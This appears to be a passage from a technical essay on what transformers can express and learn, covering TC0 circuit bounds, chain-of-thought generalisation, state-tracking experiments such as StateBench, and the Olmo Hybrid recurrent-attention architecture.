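A defender of the TC0 bound can object that the theorem only rules problems out, yet the comparison scored "not ruled out" as "easy", as Altabaa and colleagues acknowledge. All the mismatches in the TC0 row are tasks that the bound permits but the models failed (9, 8 and 13 in the three experiments). The bound rules out only two of the 19 tasks, deciding whether a path connects two nodes in a directed or an undirected graph, and even that depends on standard conjectures. Models failed both in all three experiments. The results do not contradict the theorem, and no change to training could, because the bound applies to every setting of the parameters.

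This reply defends the theorem, but the theorem still does not explain the failures. The small transformers failed the path tasks even on graphs with eight nodes. For any fixed size, some constant-depth circuit solves the problem, so a bound on growth with n cannot account for that failure. Difficulty with learning is the more likely cause, as it was for the simpler task of checking whether a given edge appears in a list. That task is in TC0, yet the transformers also failed it when training labelled only the final answer. When Altabaa and colleagues put the question first and labelled every edge, the transformers learned the task at every size except 128.

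So a model's failure on a problem outside TC0 is weak evidence for the circuit account unless the same model can learn comparable problems inside TC0. The theorem predicts that failures outside TC0 will persist whatever the data, labels or optimiser, provided the inputs are long enough and the model answers in a single pass. Failures like the one on edges might disappear if one of these were changed.

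### Learning a chain of thought

The objection also applies to chain of thought, because a model trained on short chains may not continue correctly on long ones.

In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied an idealised learner that fits every example up to some length and prefers simple networks. Earlier work had proved that such a learner generalises to longer inputs whenever a C-RASP program can do the task. Kraus and colleagues proved that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard positional encodings, if a C-RASP program can generate the chain of thought for a yes/no problem, the problem is in TC0. A single pass is already limited to TC0, so under these conditions the chains of thought that the learner is guaranteed to generalise don't let the model solve yes/no problems outside that class.

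Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, had reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that transformers with a length-generalising chain of thought can carry out any computation. For arbitrary inputs, however, their proof adds a relative positional encoding, which represents the distance between tokens, and Kraus and colleagues note that no one has yet trained language models with that particular encoding. The proof doesn't need this encoding when the input is a single symbol repeated n times. That case does not contradict the TC0 result if the circuits can be non-uniform, because there is only one such input of each length and each circuit can have its answer built in, as in the halting example.

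Kraus and colleagues also recover full computing power by letting the vocabulary grow with the problem. Each memory cell gets its own label, called a signpost token, and the chain of thought records changes to the cell rather than its values. If the log for one cell reads 0→1, 1→0, 0→1, the cell has changed to 1 twice and to 0 once, so it now holds 1. The model can work this out by counting, so it doesn't need to find the latest entry, a task that transformers do unreliably on long inputs.

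A transformer can learn parity without signposts if its chain of thought has a suitable format. For the input 1101, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd", alternating until it has written more words than there are ones, and the last word is the answer. At each step it only has to compare these two counts. In experiments with 25-million-parameter transformers trained on lengths up to 30, this format worked reliably up to length 60, while a plainer one failed. These results come from the three best runs for each format. However, Steifer (2026) proved in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* that an attention-only model with constant precision cannot compute parity unless its chain of thought grows at least as fast as some power of the input length.

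The negative result of Kraus and colleagues depends on C-RASP as a test of what generalises, and that test is imperfect. In the experiments of Altabaa and colleagues, 5 of the 27 configurations learned a task that no C-RASP program can do, which was to find the previous occurrence of a symbol and report what followed it. Those 5 generalised to inputs eight times longer than those in training. Real models also have a fixed context window, so a finite number of signposts would be enough for them.

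Even where C-RASP guarantees generalisation, the guarantee does not specify how long the training examples must be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the program, even for programs with two layers, and that the same is true of transformers with two or more layers. Two short programs can give the same output on every string up to an enormous length and then differ on longer ones. For fixed-precision transformers, a sufficient length can be calculated, but it is exponential in the size of the network.

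### Theory and practice at Dagstuhl

The learnability group at the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar also started from the fact that theorists have studied what networks can express far more than what they learn in training. It asked which tasks a given training algorithm can learn, and whether anyone can answer that without analyzing the algorithm in detail. Sharpness was one candidate answer, though the group suspected it would be incomplete.

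Gail Weiss showed the group a training problem unrelated to expressive power. A transformer learns quickly to do either of two tasks, copying a string or writing each of its symbols twice. When Weiss trained one on both together, copying took about eight times as long to learn, although the network was easily large enough for both. A warm-up period on copying alone removed most of the delay. The group had several hypotheses about the cause but no explanation.

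Another group, which included Sabharwal, discussed how theory could help people who build language models. One suggestion was impossibility proofs, so that engineers do not waste time on systems that cannot work. The group also observed that in most sciences a theory generates hypotheses, experiments test them, and the results change the theory. Barcelo and colleagues report that the group agreed "this loop is not yet well established" for language models, because large experiments mostly aim at better benchmark scores.

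## Tracking swaps in theory and in trained models

The worst-case objection is easiest to test on swap tracking. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a fixed-depth transformer must get some lists of swaps wrong, but those lists could be extremely long or ones that nobody would ever write. Daniel Hsu's remark to Quanta Magazine that a transformer may handle special cases "just fine" applies to the rare lists. As for long lists, every real model has a maximum input length, so the practical question is how many layers a given length requires.

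### Four layers per doubling

Merging n swaps in pairs takes log₂ n rounds, so eight swaps take three rounds and 1,024 take ten. If each round uses a fixed number of layers, the depth a transformer needs grows only with log n.

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out the cost in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. For inputs of up to n symbols, a transformer with

$$4\lceil \log_2 n\rceil + 5$$

layers can track the state of any finite-state machine (the brackets mean rounding up). That is 17 layers for eight swaps and 45 for 1,024. Conversely, 32 layers are enough for 64 symbols and 80 layers for 262,144. The larger figures in the paper's introduction, 107 and about 440,000, leave out the rounding.

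These networks differ from length to length, but another construction in the paper uses the same parameters at every length. It repeats a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times before nine final layers, which makes 89 layers for 1,024 swaps. Adding width or a chain of thought is less efficient than adding depth. At fixed depth, no polynomial increase in width is enough if TC0 and NC1 differ, and a chain of thought has to grow faster than log n. Merrill had already told Quanta Magazine that chain of thought "might not be the most economical way" around the limits of a single pass.

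This reply concedes that fixed depth is enough for bounded inputs. It also implies that trained networks should need a constant number of extra layers each time the input length doubles, a prediction that experiments could refute.

To test it, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 tokens. Each token was one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, which makes the task as hard as swap tracking. The network had to give the cumulative rearrangement at every token. For each network size, they took the best of several runs and recorded the last position with at least 95% accuracy. Networks with a width of 512 and 6 to 24 layers closely followed

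$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8,$$

where d is the number of layers and n the length reached. By this formula, 6 layers reach about 23 tokens, 12 reach 55 and 24 reach 310. Extra width helped far less. With six layers, each doubling of the width added about seven tokens, so reaching 100 tokens would take a width of roughly 840,000. The widest network they trained had 1,024.

The trained networks therefore needed 4.8 more layers for each doubling of sequence length, close to the four in the construction. They also handled much longer sequences at a given depth than the construction, which guarantees only 16 symbols with 24 layers. If the trend continued, 32 layers would cover about a thousand updates. Few texts contain a thousand consecutive rearrangements of the same five objects, so the theorem would rarely matter for a network of that depth trained on this task alone. This conclusion does not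 carry over to general-purpose language models, because they are not trained on 100 million such sequences with the answer given at every step.

### The same data, other networks

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, had run an earlier version of this experiment with more controls. They compared transformers with a simple recurrent network and with S4 and Mamba, two "state-space" architectures that look recurrent but that, as they proved, are also confined to TC0. They also used three tasks with 60 possible states each:

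- even rearrangements of five objects;
- even rearrangements of four objects, combined with a clock that has five hours;
- addition on a clock that has 60 hours.

If TC0 and NC1 differ, only the five-object task lies outside TC0. For each task and length, the experiment tested how many layers were needed to exceed 90% accuracy.

A one-layer recurrent network learned all three tasks at every length tested, as did a variant of S4 in which each input fully controls how the state changes. On the five-object task, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. The recurrent network learned from the same data, so the data cannot explain why the others needed more layers.

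But transformers, S4 and Mamba also needed more layers for the task with four objects and a clock, which is in TC0. Growing depth therefore does not by itself show that a task lies outside TC0. Merrill and colleagues suggested that either these networks cannot express a constant-depth solution, or they can but training has trouble finding it.

The paper also argues that hard cases occur in code, stories and chess. Its chess proof uses a sequence of twelve moves that swaps two of five black pieces while White moves a piece back and forth. The proof requires a notation that gives only the start and end squares of each move. Standard notation also names the piece, which may make tracking easier. The proof also leaves out the rule that repeated positions lead to a draw. It shows that tracking chess pieces is as hard as tracking swaps in the worst case, but not how often similar cases come up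 in games.

### Inside the trained networks

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined how transformers carry out the task. They trained small language models, most already pretrained on text, to give the arrangement of three or five objects after every step of a 100-step sequence. They trained simple classifiers to predict the arrangement from each layer's vectors. They also replaced some of the vectors with those from a different input to see which ones affected the answer.

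The networks consistently learned one of two methods, neither of which goes through the list one step at a time. Some merge rearrangements in pairs, much as in the theorists' constructions, so the vector at a position covers the last eight steps after three layers and the last sixteen after four. Others begin with a shortcut. Their early attention heads pick out the rearrangements made of an odd number of swaps, and the network computes whether the number of these rearrangements is odd or even. This rules out 60 of the 120 arrangements of five objects, and merging narrows down the remaining 60.

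The shortcut computes parity over as many as 100 tokens, but Altabaa and colleagues' small transformers could not learn parity on eight bits. Li's networks received the correct state after every step, which may explain the difference.

Both methods worked almost perfectly up to about the training length, then accuracy fell steeply. Pure merging generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. For five objects, the theorem predicts that a fixed-depth network must fail once sequences are long enough. Accuracy dropped the same way with three objects, a task inside TC0, so the cutoff probably comes more from training than from any limit on what the network can express. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use either method when they follow a situation described in ordinary prose.

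### Easier kinds of tracking

Swaps are the hardest kind of update with finitely many states, and easier updates may be far more common in practice. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduced StateBench, which divides state tracking into four levels. At the easiest, each variable gets a value once and keeps it. At the second, a program may overwrite a variable with a new constant. The third level has updates that depend on the old value, such as adding 5 on a clock, and the fourth has swaps between variables.

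The paper proves that log-precision transformers with saturated attention can handle all the levels below swaps. If TC0 and NC1 differ, they cannot handle any harder task with finitely many states. The proof covers the task with four objects and a clock, so training difficulty more likely explains the extra layers there. However, the proof assumes saturated attention, while real transformers use soft attention.

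The boundary between what transformers can and cannot do is different in trained models than in theory. The researchers trained networks with 275 million parameters on lists of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on lists of up to 64,000. Even on the easiest level, transformers failed when the lists were long enough. Those with RoPE, a common positional encoding, worked up to about ten times the training length, while those with no positional encoding got worse as soon as lists exceeded the training length. On swaps, transformers did not fully learn the task even at the training lengths.

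Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer designed for parallel training, was perfect on the three easier levels up to 64,000 updates. On swaps, the accuracy of its stronger version declined beyond about ten times the training length, although some parameter settings would track swaps at every length. Showing that an architecture can express a task therefore doesn't guarantee that a trained model will generalise to longer inputs either.

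Pretrained models did worse. Two open 7-billion-parameter models, one with Gated DeltaNet layers, scored about 90% on constant overwrites but no better than chance on swaps at every length. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models handled the two easiest levels well but fell to chance on both clock additions and swaps as inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. Clock additions are in TC0, so the TC0 boundary does not separate what these models can do from what they can't.

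Reasoning models generate many intermediate steps, so their success on long sequential problems does not refute a theorem about a single pass. It does not confirm that the theorem matters in practice either, because a chain of thought also helps with problems inside TC0, such as parity, where the difficulty is learning a solution.

The benchmark paper offers some evidence that the harder levels matter for code. For real Python functions, it measures the share of steps at which a change to a variable could alter the output. This share was very low for many functions and very high for many others. High shares are typical of swaps (median 0.75), but clock additions have about the same median (0.76), so the measurement cannot show whether ordinary code needs the kind of tracking that the theorem rules out.

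### Olmo Hybrid

Merrill's largest practical reply is the language model described in *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026). It replaces three-quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, with Gated DeltaNet layers. The design follows what Merrill calls the expressivity thesis: an architecture should be "as expressive as possible" while researchers can still train it on huge amounts of data. The classical advice in machine learning is to limit expressivity, since a more flexible model can fit noise. The thesis relies on recent evidence that deep networks tend to learn simple solutions anyway.

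A Gated DeltaNet layer keeps a running state and multiplies it at each token by a matrix of the form $I - \beta kk^\top$. With $k = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, two settings of β give

$$\beta = 1:\ \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \beta = 2:\ \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The left matrix turns the pair (3, 7) into (5, 5), and the right one swaps it to (7, 3). Many versions of the layer keep β at 1 or below. Olmo Hybrid allows values up to 2, so the matrix can have a negative eigenvalue. The swap has one because it reverses the sign of the difference between the two numbers.

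In theory, a hybrid of recurrent and attention layers can do more than either kind of layer alone. Suppose a program swaps several pointers and then uses one of them to look up an entry in a long list. A hybrid can use recurrence to track the swaps and attention to do the lookup. Recurrence alone has too little memory for the list, and attention alone cannot track the swaps if TC0 and NC1 differ. With enough padding, hybrids can solve every problem in NC1.

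Small four-layer models trained on short programs that reassign five variables gave these accuracies, where guessing scores about 20%:

| Updates | Transformer | Hybrid | Hybrid without negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| 64 | 20% | 100% | 96% |
| 128 | 23% | 100% | 36% |

The hybrid's results fit the theory well, including the effect of negative eigenvalues. The transformer's results are less informative than they look, because a limit on arbitrarily long inputs doesn't explain a failure at four updates, and the six-layer transformers in the depth experiments reached about 23.

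At full scale, the hybrid needed 35% fewer training tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same loss (prediction error) on web text, and 49% fewer to reach the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The team's example of where state tracking should help is code, but after pretraining the hybrid scored 17.1 on code and Olmo 3 scored 19.6. After further training on selected data, the hybrid was slightly ahead, at 32.9 to 32.1.

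Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller models, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and fitted the loss to

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (β here is an exponent, unrelated to the one above). The data coefficient B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. Because the exponent is only 0.22, this gap is larger than it seems. With everything else equal, the transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens to reach the same loss.

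The confidence intervals for B do not overlap, but only because the team fixed both exponents at 0.22 for every architecture. When the exponents vary freely, the intervals overlap widely. At a budget of 10²² arithmetic operations, the projected loss is 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.14 to +0.06. The results from the smaller models therefore favour the hybrid, but they do not establish how large its advantage would be at scale.

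### From swaps to exam questions

The team concedes that it is not obvious why tracking swaps should improve scores on a general exam. It proposes an explanation based on a 2023 model of training by Michaud and colleagues, which treats language as a collection of very many separate skills. The model assumes that each token depends on one skill, that a few skills are common and most are rare, and that a network learns a skill after seeing enough relevant tokens. Loss then falls smoothly as the network learns increasingly rare skills.

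Olmo Hybrid's team added the assumption that an architecture cannot express some fraction ε of the skills. The network can still approximate such a skill by memorising common cases, but this takes T′ relevant tokens where an expressible skill takes T. In the version that best matches the experiments, the data coefficient is proportional to

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,T^{\,0.22} + \varepsilon\,T'^{\,0.22}.$$

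Suppose a transformer cannot express 8% of skills and needs 100 times as much data for each. Since 100^0.22 is about 2.75, the transformer's coefficient is 0.92 + 0.08 × 2.75 = 1.14 times that of a network that can express everything. The measured ratio was 1.13. However, no one has measured ε or T′, so it is easy to choose values that produce this match, and other values would fit as well. The model also predicts that greater expressive power leaves the exponents unchanged, which agrees with the fits. Merrill and colleagues call their account plausible but warn against relying on its exact numbers.

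A more direct check is to remove negative eigenvalues from the language model and see whether its advantage disappears. The table gives the average error in bits per byte on maths, code and general questions, so lower is better. Models of the same nominal size differ somewhat in parameter count.

| Model | 370M | 760M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.839 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Hybrid with negative eigenvalues | 0.799 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
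| Hybrid without negative eigenvalues | 0.828 | 0.714 | 0.667 |
| Hybrid with Mamba2 layers | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.698 |

Gated DeltaNet's advantage survives without negative eigenvalues. The version with them was better at four of the seven sizes and the version without them at three, mostly by tiny margins. Negative eigenvalues made a large difference on 128 updates, but they hardly affect ordinary language modelling at these scales. The team acknowledges a "potential disagreement with theory" and suggests that Gated DeltaNet may have some other benefit. More stable training is one possibility.

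Expressive power could still be part of the explanation, though probably not through the ability to track swaps. Hybrids with Mamba2, a less expressive recurrent layer, did worse than those with Gated DeltaNet. The StateBench paper also proves that Gated DeltaNet can handle every task at the constant-overwrite level without negative eigenvalues, whereas a standard model of what transformers generalise on does not cover all of these tasks. Gated DeltaNet can even alternate between odd and even by using rounding. With values rounded to two decimal places, one fixed update turns the state (0.12, 0.15) into (0.11, 0.16), and the same update turns it back.
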